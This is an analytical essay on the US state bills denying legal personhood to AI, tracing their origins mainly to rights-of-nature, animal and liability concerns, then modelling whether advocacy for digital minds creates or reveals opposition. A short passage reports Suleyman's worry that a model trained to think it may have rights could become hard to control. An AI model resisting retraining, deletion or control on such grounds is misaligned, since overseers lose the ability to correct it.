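Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties under the law. Corporations have it, so they can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. No American court has recognised an AI system as a legal person, but since 2022 legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to rule this out, and four states have passed laws. The earliest laws grew mainly out of a dispute over rivers and animals, and sponsors of the newer bills mostly cite chatbots and the companies that sell them. These origins suggest that advocates for digital minds were not the main cause, even though more people argued in public over the same years that AI systems may deserve moral concern.

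### The bills up to December 2026

The four states with laws against AI personhood are Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026). Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, still counted "at least four" in November. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but it had not become law by September. Republicans held about 80 of the chamber's 101 seats, so a dozen or more Democrats must have voted for it. Ohio's bill had not left committee by March, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. In September, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in Kentucky's House, announced her own bill, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law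 would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

North Dakota's law is weaker than this count suggests. The original bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements, corporations and government bodies. Legislators removed the ban before passing the bill, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026), a law review article on the Idaho and Utah statutes. The law now only defines "person" for interpreting the state code.

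Accounts of Idaho's law disagree about its number because there were two bills. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 647* (2022) records the earlier version, introduced on 16 February 2022, which denied personhood to "animals", a category that includes human beings. On 1 March the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, introduced a new text that applied only to nonhuman animals and protected existing corporations. This became the law, House Bill 720. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) shows that it passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, and that the governor signed it on 31 March. AI Frontiers dates the law to late 2022, which would place it around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November, but the governor signed it eight months before that release.

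None of the bills that The Regulatory Review discusses requires a review of the science or has a sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. A law passed during a brief panic therefore stays in force after the panic ends unless a majority votes to repeal it, so voiced opposition can outlast the private opposition behind it. The Regulatory Review suggests that Oklahoma could have required its legislators to vote again after ten years. It also warns of what happened after 1996, when Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its money to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but its funding fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. The AI bills do not restrict research money, so the comparison shows only that institutions may read more into a law than its text requires.

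### Orangutans, a tree and a robot brothel

Nichols was mainly concerned with animals and nature. Since 2006, a movement for the "rights of nature" has persuaded some American towns and several foreign governments to give legal rights to rivers, forests or ecosystems. In New York, animal advocates had gone to court to free an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo. *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, an Associated Press report carried by East Idaho News when the bill was new, describes the bill's purpose as preventing future efforts of this kind. Nichols told senators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that farm animals might gain personhood.

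When a colleague asked whether campaigns for nonhuman personhood were causing problems in Idaho, Nichols replied that there were none in the state and that the bill was "proactive". Her examples came from elsewhere and included an orangutan that had supposedly brought its personhood to Florida from another country, a tree that owned itself, and a planned brothel in Texas whose robots were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman describes the sponsors' examples of personhood out of control as apocryphal.

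The brothel was the only one of these examples that involved anything like AI, and it was a business plan rather than a campaign. Still, AI was not wholly an afterthought. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, quotes Nichols as saying that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". Nichols later told Kalantry by email that personhood for AI would confuse courts and contracts and undermine natural rights, which she said come from human dignity and "the Creator". She wrote this after ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed, so it is weaker evidence of her reasons in 2022 than the hearings are.

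Few of Idaho's 105 legislators had probably voiced a view on AI personhood before February 2022, yet 80 of them voted against it. Most would probably have opposed it a year earlier if asked. One senator told the chamber that he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". The legislators' opposition was latent, and they voiced it when a sponsor prompted by farm businesses gave them an occasion. Advocates for digital minds played no visible part, so the case resembles the elite-led mobilisation against gay rights.

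In 2020 Florida barred local governments from granting legal rights to plants, animals or bodies of water, after residents of Orange County tried to secure rights for two rivers. That provision did not cover AI. Opponents of rights for nature were therefore already passing laws before the sponsor of Idaho's bill added AI to the list, which other states then copied.

### An elephant in New York and a river in Washington

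The sponsor of Utah's bill, Representative Walt Brooks, got the idea from a constituent. He told a committee that he had laughed at first, because it seemed silly to have to define a person. Then he searched online and concluded that "attorneys and environmentalists" were using personhood as a weapon. He cited a river in Brazil that had been given legal personhood, the elephant in the Bronx, and an argument about the insemination of dairy cows.

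Brooks's account is unusually helpful because he described how his opinion formed. He had no view on the subject until he read about the campaigns, so without them he would have had no bill to sponsor. But he found the idea ridiculous as soon as he heard it, which suggests he was already disposed to oppose it. The campaigns seem to have revealed his opposition and given him a reason to act on it, but none of the ones he named was for AI.

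The public was less hostile than the legislature. Six residents spoke against Brooks's bill in the House committee, and one of them cited a Utah State University survey in which 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. The House passed the bill 58 to 11, and the Senate 19 to 6. The survey's respondents may not feel strongly about rights for the lake, but the vote is still a poor guide to what residents thought.

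The clearest sign that advocacy prompted an exclusion bill comes from Washington State. In November 2024, voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against legal status for nonhuman entities and called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". But Abell took his text from Utah's law, so he could have introduced the bill without the Everett vote, as legislators in South Carolina and Missouri did with the same text.

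Abell's list of entities that could not become persons included AI, along with weather and atmospheric gases, although Everett's voters had not been asked about AI. Supporters of the river's rights therefore put the legal status of AI systems at risk in Washington, and they would have done so even if no one had advocated for digital minds.

### How the text travelled

The fullest study of the exclusion bills is *Denying Personhood to AI*, a May 2026 report by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander. They found that many of the bills share almost identical wording, and they documented coordination between states.

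The texts fall into at least two groups. Utah's law lists eleven kinds of entity that cannot be persons, including AI, inanimate objects, weather and astronomical objects. According to The Regulatory Review, bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri repeat that list and Utah's definitions. A second group of bills deals only with AI and uses different wording. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would stop the state from treating any AI system as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Ohio's bill uses the same words, according to *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary that quotes it. Wisconsin's bill uses similar ones.

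North Dakota's original bill may also have a traceable source, Idaho's abandoned House Bill 647. The North Dakota bill listed "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects", the same four categories in the same order, and left out the word "nonhuman", which Idaho later added to correct its mistake.

Because of copying, the twelve states are not twelve separate reactions, and this matters to any claim about causes. Suppose a researcher finds that bills became more common as campaigns for AI welfare grew, and treats each state as independent evidence that the campaigns provoked a response. If one group sent the same text to four of those states, the researcher has counted one decision four times. Legislators in three of the four may never have heard of the campaigns. The same problem arose with the marriage bills that 41 states considered in 1996.

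Shared text does not show why anyone wrote the original. If a campaign had provoked the first bill in a family, it would be partly responsible for every copy. For Utah's list, the sponsor's explanation points to environmentalists and animal advocates. It is harder to tell from the wording where the text used in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin came from, so the sponsors' stated reasons are the best available evidence.

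### Marriage, God and liability

Since 2025, legislators have introduced exclusion bills faster, and the bills have increasingly dealt with AI on its own. Their sponsors give different reasons from Nichols and Brooks:

| State | Reasons that sponsors have given |
|---|---|
| Ohio | People and companies might blame AI for harm they cause; only humans bear the image of God |
| Oklahoma | Companies might shift blame for accidents onto AI; people are trying to marry AI companions |
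| Kentucky | Defendants might use AI as a shield from criminal liability |

Ohio's bill would stop defendants from pleading that the AI did it (Evans 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, also argues from the Christian doctrine of *imago Dei*, that God made humans alone in his image. He told reporters that a donkey that could speak would still not be human, and that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". Some legislators also think that denying personhood will protect children from unhealthy attachments to chatbots. Smith, Caviola and Alexander consider that argument especially weak, because a child's feelings about a chatbot are unlikely to depend on its legal status.

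Representative Cole Christensen had already sponsored North Dakota's law against AI personhood in 2023. He told reporters that AI had grown in a year beyond what anyone could have anticipated, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). A month later, Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traced the law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. Neither explanation involves anyone campaigning for AI.

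Sponsors' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives. A sponsor with religious objections may talk about liability because it persuades more colleagues, and one who has read about AI rights activists may not want to give them publicity. But politicians rarely keep quiet about an unpopular opponent they could campaign against. Nichols and Brooks were eager to name environmentalists. If sponsors of the later bills had found a movement for AI rights equally alarming, they would probably have named it as often.

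### What would exist without advocacy for digital minds?

Idaho's law would almost certainly exist without advocacy for AI systems. The governor signed it before ChatGPT's release and before any large public debate about conscious chatbots, and the people who asked for it were worried about livestock. Utah's would probably exist too, since Brooks's examples were a river, an elephant and cows. But without the campaigns for nature and animals, probably neither law would have passed when it did. The case of North Dakota is less certain because the law's sponsor pointed to AI itself. But he was worried about what the technology could do, and it would have been just as powerful if nobody had proposed giving it rights.

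It is harder to tell whether the later bills would have appeared without advocacy, because several things changed at the same time. Chatbots became part of everyday life, some users fell in love with them, and researchers and companies began to seriously discuss the welfare of AI systems. A difference-in-differences comparison helps little because news of these changes reached every state. Checking whether the bills appeared where advocates were most active doesn't help either, because legislators don't need a campaign at home to act. Those in Idaho and Utah reacted to events in Florida, Texas, New York and Brazil.

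But the motives for these laws can be considered separately. Companies would want to avoid liability, and defendants would look for excuses, whether or not anyone campaigned for AI. Some people would also try to marry their chatbots, though demanding a marriage licence for a chatbot is, in a sense, advocating for it. Claggett's religious conviction is older than chatbots, and it made him ready to oppose AI personhood once he had any reason to think about the subject.

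Advocacy is more likely to have influenced the clauses that declare AI systems not to be conscious. A legislator can hold companies responsible without mentioning consciousness, so one who adds a clause denying it is presumably answering a suggestion that AI might be conscious. Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, came close to saying so. "There's a lot of confusion going on", he said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, because people were asking whether these systems had become sentient.

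But many people had come to wonder about this on their own. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that in 2023 one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Organised advocacy for digital minds was then too small to have persuaded that many people. Most of them had probably formed the impression from using chatbots or reading about them, and Maynard would have met the same confusion even if no one had campaigned.

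The movement hardly resisted the exclusion bills, which is another sign that it was small. Smith, Caviola and Alexander found virtually no organised opposition to them. The Utah residents who testified wanted to save a lake. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which represents animals, brought the lawsuit against Utah's law, and a court dismissed it in May 2025. Even a movement that can't send anyone to a hearing can alarm legislators, though, because a few striking newspaper stories would be enough.

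Advocacy for digital minds probably explains little or nothing about the early laws and at most a small part of the later bills. Drafting files and emails between sponsors and outside groups could change that assessment, especially if they showed someone circulating articles on AI welfare along with the bill's text. A bill's contents could also be evidence. The later bills deal with marriage, property, corporate office and responsibility for harm, which concern legislators for reasons unrelated to AI welfare. A bill that forbade cities or companies to protect AI systems from cruelty would be much harder to explain unless someone had asked for such protection.

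### Liebman's case that a reaction was inevitable

Liebman treats the Idaho and Utah laws as reactions to efforts to extend personhood to nature, animals and "sentient artificial consciousnesses". He argues that as such movements continue to challenge the idea that only humans matter, "this kind of legislative backlash is virtually inevitable".

His evidence is good for nature and animals, because he listened to the hearings and reports what the sponsors said. It is much weaker for AI. He says no jurisdiction had recognised AI personhood, except perhaps Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. He thinks this was probably a publicity stunt. He also places the movements for animals and nature on the left, but considers the politics of AI rights ambiguous.

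His link between the bills and the far right also fits Idaho and Utah better than the later bills. Nichols and Brooks are very conservative Republicans, but Kentucky's sponsor is a Democrat, and Oklahoma's bill had wide support in both parties. The liability argument appeals to legislators who have no interest in a culture war.

"Virtually inevitable" is also hard to test by looking at two states that passed laws. Tamaqua, a borough in Pennsylvania, recognised rights of nature in 2006, sixteen years before Idaho acted. By September 2026, 38 states had not considered an exclusion bill. A better test would count how many places with campaigns for nonhuman rights produced such a bill within, say, five years, and would also count bills in places without a campaign, such as Idaho.

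Liebman uses "backlash" to mean a response by legislators, so his claim could be true even if public opinion did not change. If he is right that a reaction is bound to come, advocates may have more influence over when it comes than over whether it does. He also shows that the sponsors were often opposing a caricature of what advocates wanted, which advocates have limited control over. Careful campaigning would not have stopped a Utah senator from asking how a cow could get a driving licence.

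Most people who have studied these bills also criticise them, which is a reason for some caution. Alexander and Caviola, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, want legislators to keep their options open. Liebman runs a law school programme on justice for animals. Kalantry is an exception, since she agrees that AI should not have legal personhood at present, but she thinks the legislators' reasons are incoherent. The researchers' views do not affect the bills' dates, votes or shared wording.

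### What the public thought before the newer bills

In 2023, 69% of American adults in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the source of the figures in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, supported a ban on sentient AI. The survey took place about two years before bills dealing with AI alone began to multiply, so it gives some idea of how much opposition already existed.

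But people who want to ban sentient AI do not necessarily oppose rights for it. Some may fear it, while others may worry that it would suffer. Liebman cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a moratorium on research that could produce sentient AI because of the suffering it might create. In the 2023 survey, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 38% supported legal rights for it, so at least 7% supported both, and as many as 38% may have.

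The remaining 62% did not support legal rights, but that figure includes people who were unsure. Some answers may also be what Converse called non-attitudes, given by people with no real opinion on the question. The figures show that the public was already wary before the newer bills appeared, and that Oklahoma's 94 to 2 vote was far more lopsided than public opinion was in 2023. They can't show whether opinion hardened in 2025 and 2026, when exclusion bills multiplied.

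### Suleyman, Hoel and Aguirre

In late 2026, prominent people in technology and science also spoke out against AI rights, and the influence of AI welfare work on them is much easier to see. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), a September essay, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, complains of a "growing chorus" of people who argue that AI may be conscious. His notes mention the AI Rights Institute and a Guardian article by Caviola and the philosopher William MacAskill.

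Suleyman's main target is the AI company Anthropic. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its model Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave and which the company uses in training. In it, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Suleyman argues that a powerful system trained to think it may have rights could become impossible to control.

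In October, Anthropic announced a rule against sustained and needless abuse of its models. In December, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported Suleyman's remarks in a podcast interview as a criticism of Anthropic's efforts to protect its models. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that he also objects to giving Claude's own welfare a place in its training, which he had criticised in September, before the rule was announced. In August 2025, he had published an essay urging companies to build AI for people and not to be a person.

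Suleyman had voiced his opposition more than a year before Anthropic's rule, so the rule did not create it, but it did give him another occasion to speak and more listeners. Anthropic's earlier decision to mention welfare in the constitution had more effect, because it gave him a specific practice to oppose. Without that decision, he would probably have held the same view of AI rights but argued against them less urgently.

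Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They respond to a wider set of developments: scholars' proposals to give AI legal personhood, "a growing commitment to AI moral welfare", the growing abilities and human-like design of AI systems, and a plan under discussion in Delaware for a type of company that an AI agent could run alone. The Delaware plan worries them because it would in practice give an AI some of a corporation's rights, whether or not anyone believed it was conscious. They fear that almost any right granted to AI would lead to others, until people lost control.

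Unlike Claggett, they don't rule out conscious machines. They argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood if they were. Their proposals include keeping every AI system under human control and designing new ones to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) writes that it would be wrong to refuse personhood merely because a system runs on silicon. He also predicts a "substantial push" for AI personhood soon, from individuals, companies and AI systems themselves.

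Hoel is thus opposing a campaign he expects rather than one that has already happened, much as Nichols did in Idaho. Unlike Nichols, he and Aguirre can point to real proposals. If advocates for digital minds had said nothing since 2022, the Delaware plan and the growing abilities of AI would still have given Hoel and Aguirre reasons to write, though their paper would probably have been shorter.

All four state laws predate Suleyman's September essay and *The Rights Monster*, so neither could have influenced them. Future sponsors may find both useful because their arguments about control and consciousness don't depend on religion. If bills in 2027 quote Suleyman on Claude's constitution, they will be partly traceable to advocacy for digital minds, because he was replying to it.

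## Does the distinction change whether early advocacy for digital minds does net harm?

Advocates who campaign for digital minds now can expect opponents. Some, like Suleyman, would have opposed AI rights anyway, so a campaign should not be blamed entirely for their opposition. The distinction between created and revealed opposition can therefore change the decision to campaign, but only if most of the latent opposition would have surfaced without a campaign.

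Opposition that a campaign creates counts fully against it. Opposition that it reveals also counts fully if it would otherwise have stayed hidden, since an objection that nobody acts on does digital minds little harm. If the opposition would have surfaced anyway, only the extra harm from its surfacing sooner counts against the campaign.

### What a campaign costs

Suppose an organisation is planning a public campaign for AI welfare. It expects the opposition that follows to do 100 units of harm over ten years, through hostile laws and through companies that drop their welfare policies. Created opposition accounts for 20 of these units and revealed opposition for 80. Let p be the chance that the revealed opposition would have surfaced anyway, and let d be the penalty for early arrival, meaning the share of its harm that comes from surfacing sooner. The campaign's cost is then

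20 + 80 × (1 − p) + 80 × p × d

| | p = 0.9, d = 10% | p = 0.3, d = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Created opposition | 20 | 20 |
| Revealed, would have stayed hidden | 8 | 56 |
| Revealed, would have surfaced anyway | 7.2 | 12 |
| Cost of the campaign | 35.2 | 88 |

If the campaign also brings 50 units of benefit, the net result is a gain of 14.8 units in the first case and a loss of 38 in the second. The same people would sign the same petitions in both cases. An organisation would call off both campaigns if it blamed itself for all 100 units, and go ahead with both if it blamed itself only for the opposition it created.

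The campaign breaks even when p × (1 − d) equals 0.625, where p is the chance that the opposition would have surfaced anyway and d is the penalty for early arrival. It does net harm if p is below 62.5%, even with no penalty, or if d is above 37.5%, even if the opposition was certain to surface.

Under the formula, it matters more in the first case whether opposition was created or revealed. The damage there could be as low as 19 units if all the opposition were revealed and as high as 100 if it were all created. In the second case, the range is only 85 to 100, because most of the hidden opposition would have stayed hidden anyway, so bringing it out does almost as much damage as creating it. The organisation should therefore call off the campaign in the second case, whatever the split.

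The organisation has to treat the benefits in the same way. Suppose 30 of the 50 units come from AI companies adopting welfare policies that they would have adopted a little later anyway, and 10% of the value of those policies comes from having them sooner. The campaign's benefit is then 20 + 3 = 23 units, which is less than its harm even in the first case. Advocates who assume that their opponents would have appeared anyway, but that their supporters would not, will make almost any campaign look good.

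### How much worse is early opposition?

If revealed opposition does 8 units of harm a year for ten years, a campaign that brings it out one year early has a penalty of 10%, and one that brings it out five years early has a penalty of 50%. This assumes that every year counts equally, which is doubtful for digital minds. In his 2026 essay *Open strategic questions for digital minds*, Lucius Caviola expects the vast majority of digital minds, if they ever exist, to come after the transition to advanced AI. If he is right, a ban on AI personhood passed in 2027 would do little harm that year, and its harm would depend on whether it was still in force when many digital minds existed.

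The exclusion bills have no expiry dates, so a ban could easily last that long. Suppose that, without a campaign, a state legislature would first consider a ban in 2032 and would have a 40% chance of passing it. With a campaign, it considers the ban in 2027, when legislators know less about AI, and has a 90% chance of passing it. If one in five such bans is repealed by 2032, the campaign raises the chance that a ban is in force that year from 40% to 72%, even though the opposition would surface either way. The penalty for early arrival is 32 ÷ 72, or 44%, which is high enough to make the campaign above a mistake.

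Early opposition can also help a movement. Losing a vote in 2027 might show advocates which arguments put people off, at a time when few or no digital minds exist to be harmed by the loss. Opponents can also push a movement's supporters to agree on an agenda, as Bishin and colleagues noted. If these benefits made early opposition 10% less harmful than later opposition, the penalty would be −10%, and the harm in the first case would fall from 35.2 to 20.8 units.

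A movement can learn from an early fight only if its members take part, and almost nobody organised against the exclusion bills. Alliances are also unsettled. Caviola thinks that workers worried about losing their jobs may see AI welfare as putting machines before people, and that some AI safety advocates may see it as a distraction or an obstacle to controlling AI. A public fight in the next year or two could turn these groups into opponents before advocates have talked seriously with either. The penalty for advocating early is therefore probably well above zero for now.

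### Who expects advocacy to create opponents?

Few writers on the timing of advocacy rely on the claim that campaigns turn neutral people into opponents. Caviola expects a deep division whatever advocates do. In the June 2026 revision of *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, he attributes it to the difficulty of measuring consciousness, conflicting economic, political and emotional incentives, and the mismatch between AI systems' internal workings and their human-like behaviour. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also warns that disagreement about AI consciousness could be deep and hard to resolve, partly because some people may become attached to AI systems while others find the whole idea absurd.

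Caviola's earlier essay, *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict*, describes likely opposition from the many people who favour their own group, from companies that could lose trillions of dollars if AI workers owned themselves, and from people who fear losing control of AI and may see AI rights as dangerous. These motives already exist, so most of this opposition is latent and p is high. In his 2026 essay, Caviola adds that conservative Christian groups largely drove the exclusion bills. If so, p is higher still, since their belief that humans are unique does not depend on anything advocates do. This explanation fits Ohio's sponsor better than the sponsors in Idaho and Utah.

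Caviola nevertheless recommends going slowly. He would start with agreement on basic principles, then require companies to ensure that AI systems don't suffer, and add rights later. He thinks granting rights too late is less bad than never granting them, so he would accept a delay that prevented a conflict with permanent results. He worries about the harm of moving too early, which can be large even if advocates create no opponents.

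An Oxford philosopher who writes the newsletter *Meditations on Digital Minds* comes closer to relying on the idea that advocacy creates opposition. In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, the philosopher warns that focusing exclusively on protecting digital minds risks "galvanizing staunch opposition from human-focused factions". People already in those factions are latent opponents, so galvanising them reveals their opposition. But the philosopher also fears polarisation, which can create opponents. Once political parties take sides, people who had no view may adopt their party's, as some Republican voters may have done on abortion.

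There is no direct evidence yet that this has happened with AI rights. Caviola and Ali Ladak found only a weak link between political conservatism and scepticism about AI consciousness. That is good news for now, but it also means a partisan fight could still create many opponents, because most conservatives have not yet taken a side because of their politics.

The philosopher's alternative is to prevent the creation of digital minds, at least until people know how to treat them decently. Governments could tax AI systems that show more signs of having morally important experiences, or require a licence to release them. People who care about digital minds and people who care only about humans could both support this, and most American adults supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023. But *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, another post in the newsletter, notes that prevention may conflict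 with the interests of AI developers, who are richer and better organised than most opponents of AI rights.

The same post also describes opposition that would follow successful advocacy. If AI systems learned to fake signs of suffering to gain protection, governments might protect too many of them, and the backlash against those bad laws could remove protections that real digital minds need. Wheaton's finding that Equal Rights Amendment campaigns without laws had no significant effect is weak evidence that laws create more opposition than campaigns do. If AI follows that pattern, advocacy will create opposition mostly after advocates win, and they can reduce it by asking for protections that are hard to exploit.

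Robert Long, founder of Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems, has a different worry. In a talk published as *Dangers on both sides*, he argues that people could wrongly deny that AI systems matter morally, which might cause suffering on a larger scale than factory farming. They could also wrongly conclude that the systems do matter, and then obstruct safety work that involves retraining or deleting them. So, he says, "there's no obvious 'cautious' option".

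Long's argument does not depend on opposition, created or latent, but it affects how to interpret the 100 units. Opposition to AI rights harms digital minds only if digital minds exist. Suppose a ban on protecting AI systems does 460 units of harm if they matter morally and saves 20 units if they don't. With a 25% chance that they matter, the ban's expected harm is 0.25 × 460 − 0.75 × 20 = 100 units. With a 5% chance, it is only 4. The expected benefits of advocacy shrink as well, so someone who doubts that AI systems will ever have experiences can expect less harm from opposition but also has a weaker case for campaigning.

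Long thinks people should prepare early. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described AI welfare work as "doing our homework", so that society doesn't enter a chaotic period with confused ideas and rashly make bad laws. This is an argument for early research, but it has little bearing on early campaigning.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also produce opponents. In *We waited too long to take animal sentience seriously*, Tobias Leenaert argues that people find it much easier to think clearly about the moral status of beings they don't yet depend on. He argues that by the time society is ready to consider whether AI systems are sentient, it will rely on them so heavily that it will have a strong incentive to decide they are not. One of his examples is the lawsuit over Happy the elephant. Some judges sympathised with the claim that she was a legal person,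 but the court rejected it, partly because of the vast consequences it foresaw for society.

If Leenaert is right, the number of people who privately oppose rights for AI will grow even without advocacy, and early advocacy could prevent some of that growth. The created part of the calculation could then be negative, as it was in Town D. The history of the exclusion bills gives his argument some support, because the farm businesses that approached Idaho's sponsor were worried about the animals they depended on. But dependence on AI may work differently. People who talk to an AI companion every day may grow fond of it, and moral concern for AI rose as chatbots spread. Leenaert also concedes in a footnote that attributing feelings to machines too readily could trigger a backlash that makes people dismissive later.

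Oscar Delaney, in *Is AI welfare work puntable*, examines the case for leaving AI welfare to more capable AI systems, which could do the equivalent of millions of years of research on it. He thinks that case is weaker than it looks, because a small group of people or AI systems might lock in society's values before the research happens. AI companies may also become less receptive as welfare measures cost them more. He still advises against asking for anything as controversial as legal rights, and prefers small steps, such as letting AI systems leave conversations, and outreach to narrow groups, such as people in the AI industry.

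The Sentience Institute, which runs the AIMS survey, reached a similar position before ChatGPT existed. *The Importance of Artificial Sentience* (Harris, 2021) argued that acting early would give advocates substantial influence over research and regulation. It advised them to avoid mass outreach for the time being and start with researchers and with advocates for animals and future generations, who seemed less likely to "countermobilize or denounce" them. The institute has mostly kept to this. In an article written after ChatGPT's release, it described its team as almost exclusively focused on research, although the article's writer had also published an op-ed headed "We Need an AI Rights Movement".

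Harris and Delaney both choose audiences that contain few latent opponents. Their advice therefore makes sense whether advocacy would create opposition or reveal it, and it doesn't require estimating p. But quiet work does nothing about the growing dependence on AI that Leenaert describes, since most of the people who come to depend on AI will never hear about that work.

### When one organisation decides for everyone

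The decision is harder because any one organisation can make it for all the others. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten organisations that share the same goals and must each judge whether to bring digital minds into national politics now. Waiting would probably lead to better policies, because the science would be further along, but the policies might come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. In this example, waiting is the better choice, and each organisation has a 90% chance of seeing this. The chance that all ten see it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead and politicises the subject for everyone.

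The philosopher suggests that organisations ask others to criticise their plans before acting. If that cut each one's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance that nobody goes ahead would rise to 74%. A majority vote would do much better, because at least six of the ten would have to be wrong. Even with the error rate still at 10%, the chance of that is about one in 7,000.

These figures assume that the organisations make their mistakes independently, but people in a small field read the same essays and attend the same meetings, so they will often be wrong together. A vote will therefore go wrong more often than one time in 7,000, and a lone mistake is less likely than 65%. Requiring everyone to agree would not solve the problem, because one mistaken organisation could then block a worthwhile campaign.

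### How an organisation could test its own effect

An organisation that considers the two cases in the table equally likely should not campaign, because the average harm is 61.6 units and the benefit is 50. To justify campaigning, it would have to be at least 72% sure that it was in the first case. If it could find out beforehand, it would campaign only in the first case and gain 7.4 units on average. It could learn a good deal about which case it was in by trying its outreach in some towns and not in others.

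The first step is a baseline survey of private and voiced opposition. Researchers could ask residents anonymously whether the state should ever protect AI systems by law, with "don't know" as an option, and then invite them to sign a letter to a state legislator opposing such protection. The share who object anonymously approximates private opposition, and the share who sign measures voiced opposition.

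Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, argues for collecting such data now. Attitudes will probably change as AI advances, but researchers can measure the change only if they know where it started. Existing surveys can't replace a baseline in the chosen towns. The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* included 1,099 American adults recruited through the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. If an organisation had targeted a random half of the Ipsos sample with outreach, the survey could have reliably detected only effects of at least 8 or 9 percentage points.

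Next, researchers pair similar towns and toss a coin to decide which town in each pair gets the outreach, so that the organisation doesn't choose the towns itself. The towns should be far enough apart that local news from one doesn't reach another. Researchers then interview the same residents again about six months later, because some reactions fade quickly, as the anger at the Grand National protest did.

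To detect a 3-point difference in opposition, the number of people needed in each group is

16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,400

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly divided, which is the largest it can be. The 16 is rounded and gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting a 1.5-point effect would take four times as many people.

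The formula treats all 4,400 as independent, but residents of one town share employers, churches and newspapers. If researchers interview m people in each town, and a fraction ρ of the variation in opinion lies between towns, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as large. With ρ at 0.02, this gives:

| Interviews per town | People per group | Towns per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,100 | 307 |
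| 50 | 8,800 | 176 |
| 200 | 22,100 | 111 |

Interviewing the same people before and after the outreach reduces the number the test needs. If their two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, it needs only about half as many people, plus some extra to allow for those who drop out. The outreach also has to reach enough residents. If only 30% notice it, it must turn one in ten of those who do into opponents to raise opposition in the town by 3 points.

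Suppose the follow-up finds this:

| Six months later | Towns without outreach | Towns with outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Residents privately opposed | 40% | 43% |
| Opponents who sign the letter | 35% | 50% |
| Residents who sign the letter | 14% | 21.5% |

Outreach raised voiced opposition by 7.5 points, of which 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points are created opposition and 40 × 0.15 = 6 points are revealed, the same 20 to 80 split as in the campaign above. The margin of error on the 3 points is about 2 points, so the created share could be from 7% to 30%. If p is 0.9 and the penalty is 10%, the harm is between 25 and 43 units, and the campaign is still worthwhile.

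The towns without outreach can also help estimate p. Suppose that two years later the share of opponents there who sign has risen from 35% to 48.5%. That closes nine-tenths of the 15-point gap, which suggests that p is about 0.9. If surfacing two years early out of ten means a 20% penalty, the campaign's harm is 42.4 units, not far below its benefit. But these towns also hear national news. If other organisations were campaigning during those two years, some of the opposition surfaced because of them, and 0.9 overestimates what would have happened without any advocacy.

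National politics could interfere in another way. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* suggests that a single incident could make the subject a leading issue in national politics. If that happened during the test, opponents in both groups of towns might start speaking up, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The organisation would learn that p was high, but not what its outreach would have done in a year without such an incident.

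The test would also miss the reaction of legislators, which is one of the most important. Harris describes a 2020 experiment by Lima and colleagues in which support for robot rights seemed to increase most when people saw a list of nonhuman entities that already have legal personhood, such as a river in New Zealand. Similar examples prompted the sponsor of Utah's law to act. Advocates who relied on a survey of residents would therefore choose a message that could provoke the next exclusion bill.

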